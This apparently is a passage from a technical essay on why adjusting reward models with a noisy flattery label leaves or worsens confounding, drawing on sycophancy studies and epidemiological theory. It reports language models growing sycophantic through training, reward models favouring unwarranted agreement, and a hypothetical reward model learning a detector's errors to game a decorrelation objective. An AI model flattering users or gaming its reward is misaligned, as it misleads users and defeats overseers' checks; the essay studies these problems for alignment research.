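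With normally distributed errors, increasing n always improves the result, though slowly. A larger n can fail to help when extreme errors are more common. Suppose a fault in the scoring software gives one response in a thousand an absurdly low flattery score, regardless of its content. The fault determines fewer than 1% of choices among eight candidates, but more than 99% among 5,000. A response chosen because of the fault is on average as flattering as one picked at random, so the developer would get better results with eight candidates than with 5,000.

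Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this for reinforcement learning in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They study a model that maximises a noisy reward, with a KL penalty for diverging from the starting model. If the error is independent of true quality and light-tailed (large errors become rare at least exponentially fast), then relaxing the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model. The penalty does not prevent this, because a policy can greatly raise its average reward by making a few extreme responses slightly more likely, which barely increases the divergence. The open reward models they tested gave results consistent with light tails.

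A yes-or-no label cannot have extreme errors, but selection on it still reaches a limit because every passing response gets the same label. At 10% prevalence, 2.3% of the responses that pass the detector in the running example are flattering, and generating more candidates does not change that share. If the detector produces a score, the developer can tighten the cut-off as the number of candidates grows, and the outcome then depends on how well the detector separates the responses it scores as cleanest. According to a theoretical analysis that Gupta and Joshi cite, the detector's behaviour at the strictest cut-offs limits how accurate selection can become, and this limit cannot be predicted from tests with few candidates.

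## What remains after controlling for a trait with a noisy label

A developer may want to stop the reward model from rewarding flattery without penalising it, and may try to do this by giving the model the detector's label as an extra input. A perfect label would achieve this if flattery were the only confounder. With a noisy label, the reward model still gives part of the credit for flattery to whatever tends to accompany it.

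### Credit that belongs to flattery

After controlling for flattery with a noisy label, its remaining effect on ratings is likely to be attributed to warmth, because flattering answers are usually warm and raters who reward one also reward the other. Training with a reward model that overvalues warmth then makes answers both warmer and more flattering.

The premise that raters reward flattery has some support. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from a human preference dataset published by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers fitted a logistic regression on these features to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature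 changed the probability of a response being preferred by more than about six percentage points. The regression itself adjusts for noisy labels, because GPT-4 made mistakes on all 23 features. Some of the credit for matching beliefs may therefore belong to other qualities that GPT-4 measured badly, or some of their credit may belong to matching beliefs.

Newer work separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded responses in three preference datasets for how far they agreed with the user, and also graded whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one:

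| Type of claim | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The data may still be unsafe to train on, even though the overall preference for agreement is weak and much of it occurs where agreement is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general. Warranted and unwarranted agreement look alike and so are highly correlated, which makes them hard to separate with a noisy label.

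Finished reward models score unwarranted agreement higher than correction on many prompts. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) wrote prompts in which the user holds a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

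Evidence also suggests that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models, using three benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. A perfectly adjusted reward model would therefore have prevented little of these models' sycophancy. However, the three models learned directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without reinforcement learning against a separate reward model. Shapira and colleagues found that a model was more sycophantic after that kind of reinforcement learning than before it.

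### Comparing like with like, using a faulty label

Suppose that half of 10,000 responses are warm and half are plain. Flattery occurs in 18% of the warm ones and 2% of the plain ones, so its overall prevalence is 10%. It adds 0.30 to approval, and warmth adds nothing. The detector from the running example sorts the responses like this:

| | Warm responses | Share that flatter | Plain responses | Share that flatter | Apparent value of warmth |
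|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,000 | 18% | 5,000 | 2% | 0.048 |
| Unflagged | 4,075 | 4.4% | 4,675 | 0.4% | 0.012 |
| Flagged | 925 | 78% | 325 | 25% | 0.160 |

Adjusting for the label means comparing warm and plain responses that have the same label. If the detector were perfect, every flagged response would flatter and no unflagged response would, and warmth would appear worthless in both groups. With this detector, most flagged warm responses do flatter, while most flagged plain responses are false alarms. Warmth therefore looks more valuable among flagged responses than it did before the adjustment.

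A regression with a single coefficient for warmth averages the estimates from the two piles, with about 90% of the weight on the unflagged one, and gives warmth a value of 0.027. The true value is zero and the unadjusted value was 0.048, so 56% of the confounding remains. A reward model that estimated the value of warmth separately in each pile, and then scored new responses as if they were unflagged, would give warmth a value of 0.012, a quarter of the unadjusted figure.

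### The general formula

The same calculation works for traits measured on a scale. Let D be warmth and T flattery, both scaled to have a variance of 1, with correlation ρ between them. Approval is

Y = βD + γT + e

where β is now the true value of warmth (not a penalty, as before), γ is the approval that flattery earns, and e is everything else. The developer observes W = T + U, where the error U is unrelated to the other variables, and the label has reliability λ.

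1. Without any adjustment, the coefficient on D is β + γρ. The confounding is γρ.
2. Flattery consists of a part that warmth predicts, ρD, and a remainder with variance 1 − ρ². In a regression that already contains D, W can contribute only what D does not predict, which is this remainder plus the error U.
3. The variance of U is (1 − λ)/λ. The share of W's contribution that is real flattery is therefore

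   λc = (1 − ρ²) / [(1 − ρ²) + (1 − λ)/λ] = λ(1 − ρ²) / (1 − λρ²)

4. Attenuation reduces the coefficient on W from γ to γλc. The approval that W fails to absorb goes to D in proportion to their correlation, so the coefficient on D is

   β + γρ(1 − λc)

The quantity λc is the label's reliability after the regression has accounted for warmth. It is lower than λ whenever ρ is not zero, because warmth already predicts some of the real flattery in W but none of the error. The share of the confounding that remains, 1 − λc, simplifies to (1 − λ)/(1 − λρ²):

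| Reliability of the label | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 8% | 22% |
| 0.80 | 22% | 28% | 57% |
| 0.67 | 35% | 44% | 72% |
| 0.50 | 52% | 61% | 84% |

A reliability of 0.80 is respectable for a psychological scale. With such a label, 28% of the confounding remains when the correlation ρ is 0.6, and 57% when it is 0.9. The higher correlation also creates more confounding to begin with, so the error in the credit for warmth triples, from 0.17γ to 0.51γ. A noisy label therefore removes the smallest share of the confounding when the trait and the wanted quality are most strongly correlated, which is when a developer most needs it to work.

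Better measurement helps, but high correlations require many more raters. Each rater in the earlier example had a reliability of two thirds. To remove 90% of the confounding, a developer would have to average about 7 independent raters per response if ρ were 0.6, and about 24 if it were 0.9.

For a yes-or-no label, the formula holds in a linear regression if λ is the squared correlation between the trait and the label. For the detector in the running example, λ is 0.46 when 10% of responses are flattering, which gives the 56% reported above. When only 1% are flattering, λ falls to 0.10 and about 90% or more of the confounding remains, although there is less confounding to begin with.

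### What the adjusted reward still pays for

After the developer fits the reward model and sets W to zero, the reward for a response is the coefficient on D times the response's warmth. Shapira and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty and weak optimisation, the average amount of any trait changes in proportion to the covariance between the trait and the reward, measured on the starting model's responses.

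If warmth has no value of its own, that covariance is γρ²(1 − λc). With a reliability of 0.80, it is 0.10γ when ρ is 0.6 and 0.46γ when ρ is 0.9. In both cases, training increases flattery because it rewards warmth, even though the reward has no term for flattery. The increase is more than four times as fast when ρ is 0.9.

Even a perfect label would not completely stop training from increasing flattery. If raters value warmth for its own sake, the correct reward is βD. Its covariance with flattery is βρ, which is positive, so training on this reward still increases flattery somewhat. Adjustment can correct the weight the reward gives to warmth, but it cannot make the model produce warmth without flattery unless something else in the reward distinguishes the two.

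The formula also understates the difficulty because it assumes the reward model has only one feature. A real reward model takes the whole response as input, including features that are nearly the same as flattery, such as an opening line that calls the user's question brilliant. For a feature whose correlation with flattery is 0.99, a label with a reliability of 0.80 leaves 93% of the confounding. In the limit, the reward model detects flattery from the text as well as the raters do. The noisy label then adds no information about approval, so its fitted coefficient is zero and setting the label to zero afterwards changes nothing.

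### Simulations, and why more data does not help

Epidemiologists have known about residual confounding for decades. Greenland (1980), in *The effect of misclassification in the presence of covariates*, showed that analysts can only partly control for a misclassified confounder. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research*, a review, notes that researchers still often report controlling for a variable and conclude that it can no longer bias their result.

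*Mismeasurement and the resonance of strong confounders* (Marshall and Hastrup, 1996) examined how large the bias can get in realistic data, using a variable with no effect on disease and a confounder measured with error. When error made up 40% of the confounder's observed variance (a reliability of 0.60), the variable with no effect could appear to change risk by as much as 30%. With yes-or-no variables and 15% misclassification, the apparent change could be as much as 50%. Only strong confounding produced biases this large, but measurement error also makes strong confounding harder to detect. In the reward model, a true correlation of 0.90 between warmth and flattery appears as a correlation of 0.80 between warmth and a flattery label with a reliability of 0.80.

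*The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* (Greenwood, Gilthorpe and Cade, 2006) reports simulations that match the formula almost exactly. Each setting used 10,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 people, with a true effect of 1 for both the exposure and the confounder. With ρ = 0.5 and a reliability of 0.5, the formula predicts an estimate of 1.286 for the exposure, and the simulated average was 1.287. At a reliability of 0.1, the average was 1.463, close to the 1.5 expected with no adjustment.

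The negative correlations also matter for flattery. With ρ = −0.5 and a reliability of 0.5, the average estimate of the exposure's effect was 0.715, which is too low. Correcting the user's mistakes is probably negatively correlated with flattery, so a reward model adjusted with a noisy flattery label would undervalue correction as well as overvalue warmth.

When the confounder is only weakly correlated with the exposure, the leftover confounding may not matter. Greenwood and colleagues also analysed how iron from meat affected women's iron stores, with total energy intake as the confounder. Their questionnaire measured energy intake with a reliability of only 0.61, but the estimated correlation between true energy intake and true iron intake was 0.20. Allowing for the error in energy intake changed the results relatively little.

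The biases from several badly measured confounders can add up. Fewell, Davey Smith and Sterne (2007), in *The impact of residual and unmeasured confounding in epidemiologic studies*, simulated an exposure with no effect and either two or four confounders. The bias grew with the amount of residual and unmeasured confounding when the confounders were uncorrelated, but the pattern was more complicated when they were correlated. Under plausible assumptions, confounding alone produced apparent effects as large as those epidemiologists often publish. Preference data have many possible confounders of this kind, including length, confidence and formatting.

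A larger preference dataset would not solve the problem, because more data makes false conclusions more likely when the controlled trait is measured with noise. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) explain why in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. They imagine a town where ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise on hot days. An analyst who adjusts for recorded temperature finds no link between the two. Adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot the day felt, with a reliability of 0.40, leaves a significant link in 92% of simulated datasets of 120 days.

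They then calculated how often an analyst would wrongly conclude that a variable matters after adjusting for a confounder that fully explains its effect. The rate should be 5%:

| Sample size | Correlation of the confounder with the variable and the outcome | False findings, reliability 0.4 | False findings, reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
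| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The rate rises down the table even though the correlations weaken. As with attenuation, a larger sample only makes the wrong estimate more precise. In the example with warm and plain responses, the false value of warmth is 0.027 at any sample size. If about half the responses get a thumbs-up, the false value is less than one standard error from zero with 1,000 responses, so a developer might reasonably ignore it. It is 2.6 standard errors from zero with 10,000 responses, and 26 with a million.

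Westfall and Yarkoni found that false findings are most common at moderate reliabilities, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. They become rarer in that setting when measurement is very poor, because every observed association becomes too weak to detect. A reward model, however, reads warmth directly from the text, so a worse flattery label always leaves more confounding.

### Using the label as an outcome

A label too poor to adjust with can still help detect confounding. *Poorly Measured Confounders Are More Useful on the Left* (Pei, Pischke and Schwandt, 2018) compares two ways economists check for confounding. In a coefficient comparison, the analyst adds the suspected confounder to the right-hand side of the regression and sees whether the effect of interest changes. In a balance test, the analyst puts the confounder on the left-hand side, as the outcome, and tests whether the variable of interest predicts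 it.

Measurement error in the confounder affects the two tests differently. In the coefficient comparison, it shrinks the confounder's coefficient, so adding the confounder hardly changes the estimated effect of interest, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that confounding is not a problem. In the balance test, the confounder is the outcome, so classical error only reduces precision.

Pei and colleagues illustrate this with data on 1,773 American men, in which an additional year of schooling went with about 6.1% higher wages. Family background could explain part of this, and the data contained three rough measures of it: the mother's education, whether the household had a library card, and the man's height. Controlling for all three reduced the estimate only to 5.9%, a change that was not significant at the 5% level and would have reassured most researchers. But in the balance tests, each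 additional year of schooling went with an extra quarter of a year of mother's education, and a joint test on the three measures rejected balance with a p-value of practically zero. Schooling was related to family background, and the three measures were too poor to remove its influence.

For a reward model, a balance test before fitting would check whether warmth predicts the flattery label. In the running example, the detector flags 18.5% of warm responses and 6.5% of plain ones. This 12-point gap is J times the true gap of 16 points. With 400 responses, half warm, the balance test would detect the imbalance about 96% of the time. Comparing coefficients on the same responses would detect a change in the value of warmth only about half the time.

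The developer can also test the finished reward model. This requires sampling several responses to each prompt from the model that is about to be trained, scoring them with the reward model, and checking whether higher-scoring responses to the same prompt carry more flags. If the detector's errors are unrelated to the reward, then

Cov(W, reward) = J × Cov(T, reward)

and the covariance on the right is the one that determines, in the theorem by Shapira and colleagues, whether light training increases flattery. The test therefore gives the right direction for any detector with a positive J, however noisy. They checked a similar prediction by selecting the best of many responses. On prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, choosing among more candidates increased sycophancy, and on the other prompts it reduced it.

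The condition about errors is hard to meet. If subtle flattery both escapes the detector and earns the highest rewards, flagged responses may score below average while flattering ones score above it, and the test will indicate the wrong direction. A failed test is a sign that training is likely to increase flattery, whatever the reason. It does not show that the reward model scores anything incorrectly, since a correct reward for warmth would also fail the test.

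Neither test shows how reliable the label is. If adding a label barely changes a reward model, there may be little confounding, or the label may be too noisy to remove it. Pei and colleagues note that different combinations of error and true effects produce the same data. If the developer knows the label's reliability, λ, from another source, such as a validation sample, they can calculate the share of confounding that remains as (1 − λ)/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the label's variance that warmth predicts. The developer can observe R² directly.

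### Reward models adjusted for style and sycophancy

Most recent attempts to adjust reward models deal with style, which software can measure exactly. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, quantifies biases by counting a response's characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. But these counts have a good deal of error as measures of what a developer objects to, such as padding or gushing, because some long answers need their length.

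Removing even a countable bias is hard. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports the skew of reward models, meaning how often they prefer a response with an exaggerated feature, and compares it with the skew of human raters. The remedy was to fine-tune the models on pairs of responses rewritten to differ in that feature:

| Feature | Skew before | Skew after | Human skew | Share of the excess left |
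|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 45.2% | 33.7% | 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | about 23% | 20.9% | about 8% |

The models' average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell by only about 0.9% while a large length bias remained, so a model can score well on a general benchmark and still have a lot of bias. This result doesn't test the formula, because the method trains on rewritten pairs instead of adjusting for a label, and part of the bias may come from incomplete training.

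Other reward models have overcorrected for length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found significant length-related biases in every reward model it tested. Some of those models were trained on datasets that their developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers, and they sometimes preferred short wrong answers to correct ones. Random label error cannot explain this. Pei and colleagues show that with classical error, the adjusted coefficient always lies between the unadjusted one and the one that a perfect measurement would give. The curation probably taught the models that short answers are better. Adjustment can also do harm under some conditions when the label's errors are not random.

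Entanglement is also a problem inside the reward model. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that directly suppressing the internal activity associated with style damages performance, because the same activity carries other information. Its method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent each activation as a combination of a few components, to break the activity into narrower features, and suppresses only those that respond consistently to style. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the worse answer has the more attractive formatting. Style and substance are evidently partly separable, but flattery and warmth may be less so, because both consist of what a response tells the user.

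Most tests on sycophancy have used an easy version of it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added a sycophantic phrase to preference data as a strong but unreliable sign of the preferred response. A standard reward model learned to rely on the phrase, and the paper's method reduced that reliance. But a fixed phrase can be labeled with almost no measurement error, so the result shows what adjustment can do when the label is nearly perfect.

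*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) comes close to turning the balance test into a training objective for length. It fits a second model that predicts the reward from length alone, then trains the reward model to match human preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with those predictions. A developer could do the same with a flattery label. If the label's errors are unrelated to the reward, a reward that is uncorrelated with the label is also uncorrelated with flattery, however noisy the label is. No adjustment that uses the label as a covariate can achieve this. The drawback is that the reward model must give warmth less credit than it deserves.

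A reward model that reads the text can satisfy this objective without meeting its purpose, because it may learn to recognise the detector's errors. When 10% of 10,000 responses flatter, the detector in the running example misses 200 of them. Suppose the reward model gives one point to each of those 200, about 0.02 points to each flagged response, and nothing to the rest. Flagged and unflagged responses then receive the same average reward, so the reward's correlation with the label is zero. But flattering responses average 0.22 points, while clean ones average 0.001.

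## When adjusting for a bad label is worse than not adjusting

Adding a noisy flattery label to a reward model can make the estimated value of warmth less accurate than leaving the label out. Under the formula for residual confounding, this can't happen, because the adjusted value always lies between the unadjusted value and the true one. Epidemiologists long believed that this held generally for yes-or-no confounders, but it depends on conditions that a flattery detector can easily break.

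### The partial-control theorem

The belief goes back to *The effect of misclassification in the presence of covariates*, which described a misclassified confounder as causing only a partial loss of control. Researchers cited the result for three decades before anyone proved it. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2011), in *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder*, supplied a proof and showed that it needs an extra condition. For a reward model, their theorem requires that:

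- warmth and flattery are both yes-or-no variables (approval can be on any scale);
- flattery is the only confounder;
- the detector's errors are nondifferential, so that given flattery they depend on neither warmth nor approval;
- flattery changes approval in the same direction in warm responses as in plain ones.

The analyst compares warm and plain responses separately in the flagged and unflagged piles, then averages the results, weighted by pile size. Under these conditions the adjusted effect lies between the unadjusted and the true effect, whether the analyst reports a difference, a risk ratio or an odds ratio. If sensitivity and specificity are both at least one half, improving either one also reduces the bias.

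Ogburn and VanderWeele's counterexample breaks only the last condition. It has 1,194 people, and the confounder makes the outcome more common among exposed people and less common among unexposed people:

| | Exposed people with the outcome | Unexposed people with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder present | 39 of 339 (11.5%) | 1 of 201 (0.5%) |
| Confounder absent | 5 of 214 (2.3%) | 40 of 440 (9.1%) |

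The analyst has a measurement of the confounder with perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 0.75. The estimates are:

| Adjustment | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.016 | 1.244 | 1.263 |
| For the faulty measurement | 0.012 | 1.203 | 1.219 |
| For the true confounder | 0.013 | 1.246 | 1.263 |

The adjusted estimate is lower than both others on every scale. For the two ratios, it is also further from the truth than the unadjusted estimate, which is almost exactly right because the confounder's opposite influences nearly cancel. For the risk difference, the adjusted estimate is still closer to the truth, even though it falls outside the interval. Better measurement doesn't reliably help either. With specificity held at 0.75, lowering the sensitivity from 1 to 0.68 makes the odds ratio correct.

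A reward model would face this problem if users enjoyed flattery in a warm response but took it for sarcasm in a curt one. Ogburn and VanderWeele expect such reversals to be rare in epidemiology. They also prove that the fourth condition is unnecessary when the question is only about the effect among the exposed. For a reward model, that effect is how much approval the warm responses would lose if they were plain.

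A developer cannot check the fourth condition directly, because it concerns true flattery. *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder* (Peña, 2020) proves that checking the label is enough. If flagged responses earn more approval than unflagged ones among both warm and plain responses, or less among both, the same is true of flattery itself, and the adjusted estimate lies between the unadjusted estimate and the true effect. The counterexample fails this check because the outcome is more common with a positive faulty measurement among exposed people (10.3% against 2.3%) but less common among unexposed people (3.5% against 9.1%).

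Adjustment can still help when the check fails. Peña drew 10,000 sets of probabilities at random, and 4,891 of them passed. The adjusted estimate lay between the unadjusted estimate and the truth in all of those and in 4,460 of the 5,109 that failed, or 94% overall. Peña warns against reading the 94% as a success rate for real studies, where the probabilities are not random draws. The adjusted estimate was usually closer to the unadjusted one than to the truth, so the typical benefit was small.

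In *On the Non-Monotonicity of a Non-Differentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, Peña (2021) proves that a linear model with nondifferential error needs no such condition when the variables are measured on a scale.

### Traits with more than two levels

A developer might grade flattery on three levels, as absent, mild or severe. According to Ogburn and VanderWeele, Brenner showed in 1993 that adjusting for a misclassified confounder with several levels can produce more bias than not adjusting, or reverse the direction of the bias, even when the errors are nondifferential.

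Suppose a detector always recognises mild flattery but labels gross flattery as absent, because it reads like a joke. Mild flattery adds 0.40 to approval, gross flattery adds 0.60, and warmth adds nothing:

| | No flattery | Mild | Gross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 warm responses | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| 100 plain responses | 30 | 70 | 0 |

Without adjustment, warmth seems to raise approval by 0.20. Warm and plain responses get the same approval among those labelled mild. Among those labelled free of flattery, 60 of the 70 warm responses are grossly flattering and none of the 30 plain ones are, so warmth seems to raise approval by 0.51. The adjusted estimate is the average of the two groups, 0.26, which is worse than the unadjusted 0.20.

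Mistakes between neighbouring levels are safer. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2013) extended their result to ordered levels under tapered misclassification, in which the correct level is at least as likely as any wrong one and errors do not become more likely further from it. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (Zhang and Lee, 2024) gives another condition that also covers continuous scales. It requires that higher levels of the confounder never make the exposure less likely or lower the outcome, and that a higher measurement is always evidence of a higher true level. Normally distributed noise meets the measurement requirement, and so does sorting a continuous score into bands. Neither condition covers unordered categories, such as different kinds of deception.

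### A detector that mistakes warmth for flattery

The results so far assume that, once flattery is known, warmth has no influence on the label. This is doubtful, because a detector that learned from examples in which flattering responses were usually warm may respond to warmth itself. In the linear model, the label becomes

W = T + κD + U

where κ now measures how strongly the detector responds to warmth, D, and U is random noise as before. The error is differential if κ is not zero. Its effect on the credit for warmth follows in three steps:

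1. Subtracting κD from the label leaves T + U, the ordinary noisy label. A regression that contains D can make this subtraction itself, so D and W together carry the same information as D and T + U.
2. From the residual confounding formula, the best prediction of approval is therefore [β + γρ(1 − λc)]D + γλc(T + U), where λc depends only on the noise U.
3. Replacing T + U with W − κD and collecting the terms in D gives a coefficient on warmth of

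   β + γρ(1 − λc) − λcγκ

The bias is everything after β. The first part, γρ(1 − λc), is the residual confounding, which makes the regression overvalue warmth. The second part, λcγκ, makes it undervalue warmth. If two responses have the same label and one is warmer, warmth accounts for more of that response's label, so the regression treats it as less flattering. The regression still predicts approval as well as before, and the harm comes from holding W at zero when scoring new responses.

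With γ = 1, ρ = 0.6 and a reliability of 0.80 for T + U, λc is 0.72. The unadjusted bias is 0.60. With κ = 0 the adjusted bias is 0.17, and it falls as κ rises. It reaches zero at κ = 0.23, where the two errors happen to cancel, and then becomes negative. Above κ = 1.07 it is larger than the unadjusted bias, in the opposite direction. How much the detector must respond to the wanted quality before adjusting does more harm than good depends heavily on ρ:

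| Correlation ρ between trait and wanted quality | κ at which the bias is zero | κ above which adjusting is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 1.07 |
| 0.9 | 1.18 | 3.27 |

Unlike random noise, this fault is most dangerous when the unwanted trait and the wanted quality are nearly unrelated, because there is little real confounding to remove. For example, suppose a deception detector treats short answers as evasive, but the correlation between brevity and deception is only 0.1. At κ = 0.3, adjusting changes the bias in the value of brevity from +0.10 to −0.22, and the trained model becomes long-winded.

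A harmful adjustment can appear to work. If warmth is worth 0.30 to users and κ is 1, then in the example with ρ = 0.6, warmth has a value of −0.25 after the adjustment, so training makes the model colder. Flattery also declines, because flattering responses tend to be warm, and a developer who tracks only flattery would conclude that the adjustment had worked.

A detector might also err in the other direction and treat warmth as a sign of sincerity, which makes κ negative. At κ = −ρ, the label is uncorrelated with warmth, and adjusting for the label changes nothing. If κ is lower still, adjusting makes the reward model overvalue warmth more than it did without adjustment.

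Yes-or-no labels follow this pattern less closely. In the earlier example of 10,000 responses, 10% of which flatter, adjusting for the detector's labels left 56% of the confounding. If the detector's false-alarm rate on warm responses rises from 5% to 30%, the share left falls to 40%. At a false-alarm rate of 60%, the share rises again to 46%, because false alarms have removed so many warm responses without flattery from the unflagged group that missed flattery makes up more of that group.

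Adjusting for a yes-or-no label overcorrects more easily when the trait is common and the detector is more likely to flag warm responses, whether or not they flatter. Suppose 60% of warm responses and 40% of plain ones flatter, and flattery adds 0.30 to approval. The detector catches 95% of warm flattery and 65% of plain flattery, and it wrongly flags 35% of warm responses that don't flatter and 5% of such plain ones. Among both flagged and unflagged responses, warm ones are then about 9 percentage points less likely to flatter than plain ones. Warmth has no true effect on approval, but its estimated effect is 0.06 before adjustment and −0.03 after.

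### Adjusting for a common effect

In the last example, flattery and warmth both affect the flattery label, and fixing the value of a shared effect creates an association between its causes. The same thing happens when a label depends on the outcome.

Suppose a developer's judge model reads each response together with the user's reply, and flags the response as flattering if it is warm or if the user sounds delighted. The judge sees 1,000 responses, none of them flattering. Half are warm and half are plain, warmth has no effect on users, and half of each group delight the user. The judge flags all 500 warm responses and the 250 plain ones that delighted users. Among the flagged responses, every plain one delighted its user, but only half of the warm ones did. A reward model that adjusts for the flag would therefore learn that warmth halves the chance of delighting a user. Hiding the user's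 reply from the judge prevents this.

*On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (Pearl, 2012) gives a formula for the linear case. With all variables scaled to a variance of 1, if the exposure has no effect on the outcome and both influence a third variable with strengths a and b, adjusting for the third variable gives the exposure a coefficient of −ab/(1 − a²), which is −0.33 when a = b = 0.5.

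Adjusting for a common effect of exposure and outcome can also bias an otherwise good analysis. *Can statistical adjustment guided by causal inference improve the accuracy of effect* reports simulated case–control studies with a true odds ratio of 2. The average estimate was 2.82 with no adjustment and 2.01 after adjusting for all six confounders. Adding a common effect to the adjustment pushed the estimate below 2.

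### Amplifying the bias that remains

Adjusting for a label can do harm even if approval does not affect the label. Suppose half of a developer's data came from a version of the chatbot with a hidden instruction to be friendly. The instruction makes responses warmer but not more flattering, and it affects users' approval only through warmth. Statisticians call such a variable an instrument. A poor flattery detector might pick up only the friendly version's verbal habits, in which case its label would in effect record whether the chatbot had the instruction.

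Adjusting for an instrument increases any confounding that is present. Pearl credits this result to a 2007 paper by Bhattacharya and Vogt and a 2009 paper by Wooldridge. Let r be the correlation between the instruction and warmth. Adjustment removes the share r² of the variance in warmth. It leaves the covariance between warmth and flattery unchanged, because the instruction has nothing to do with flattery. The bias is proportional to that covariance divided by the variance that remains, so it grows by a factor of

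1 / (1 − r²)

With r = 0.8 the factor is 2.8, so a bias of 0.10 becomes 0.28. The bias grows because the instruction was producing warm responses that were no more flattering than plain ones, which diluted the confounding. Once the regression removes their contribution, a larger share of the remaining variation in warmth goes with flattery.

Most labels will have their own connection to approval. If the verbal habits also please users, adjusting for them removes one bias and amplifies another. With r = 0.8 and a remaining bias of 0.10, Pearl's condition implies that adjustment helps only if the habits' own effect on approval is at least 0.22. The condition is harder to meet the better a variable predicts the exposure, so Pearl recommends choosing covariates by their importance for the outcome. *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020) similarly argues that adding covariates because they predict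 the exposure is sure to reduce bias only if the full set removes all the confounding. The rule is less strict outside linear models, where adjusting for an instrument can sometimes reduce bias, or create it where there was none.

Amplification has one use, which is to detect confounding. A developer who assigned the friendly instruction at random knows that it is unrelated to other influences on approval. If adding it to the regression changes the estimated effect of warmth on approval, Pearl's analysis suggests that the estimate is confounded. In the linear case, the direction of the change shows the direction of the bias.

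### Removing one of two opposite biases

Unadjusted estimates are sometimes nearly right because two biases cancel. Suppose warm responses are more flattering, which raises their approval, but also contain more factual errors, which lower it. Flattery biases the value of warmth by +0.18 (an effect of 0.30 times a correlation of 0.6), and factual errors bias it by −0.15 (an effect of −0.50 times a correlation of 0.3). Flattery and factual errors are unrelated to each other. The developer has a flattery label but no record of the errors:

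| Flattery label | Bias in the value of warmth |
|---|---|
| None | +0.03 |
| Reliability 0.80 | −0.16 |
| Perfect | −0.23 |

A more accurate label gives a worse result. A perfect label removes the whole +0.18 but also amplifies the other term from −0.15 to −0.23, because flattery predicts warmth. A developer who had measured only flattery would have done better not to adjust for it.

Measurement error in the wanted quality can produce the same kind of cancellation. Suppose the developer measures warmth with raters' scores that have a reliability of two thirds. In the unadjusted regression, attenuation lowers the estimated value of warmth, while the correlation with flattery raises it. If warmth is truly worth 0.30, flattery is worth 0.25, and their correlation is 0.6, the two biases cancel and the estimate is exactly 0.30. Adjusting for a perfect flattery label lowers it to 0.17.

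In 1985 Greenland and Robins used examples of misclassification to show that adjusting for a covariate can increase the total bias, even if the covariate would have been a confounder with perfect classification. Their examples also show that the "change-in-estimate" rule, which tells analysts to adjust for a covariate whenever doing so noticeably changes the estimate, can be systematically misleading. In the example with factual errors, adding the flattery label changes the estimated value of warmth by 0.19 or more, so under the rule the developer would keep the label. A balance test would not prevent this mistake, because warmth predicts flattery. To decide whether to adjust, the developer needs to know how large the label's errors are, what they depend on, and what other biases remain.

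### Removing a concept from a model's representation

A developer can try to delete the trait from a model's representation, the list of numbers the model computes for each text, instead of adjusting a regression. One method trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the trait from these numbers, and then removes the direction the probe uses. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) repeats this until no probe can predict the trait.

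*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) showed that the probe has the same fault as a detector with κ above zero. The fault can occur even when the labels are correct, one set of features encodes only the unwanted concept and predicts it perfectly, and a separate set encodes only the wanted task. The probe maximises its margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples. If the task features help separate those examples, using them widens the margin, so the probe gives them some weight even though they add no accuracy. Removing the probe's direction then removes part of the task information and mixes the rest with the concept.

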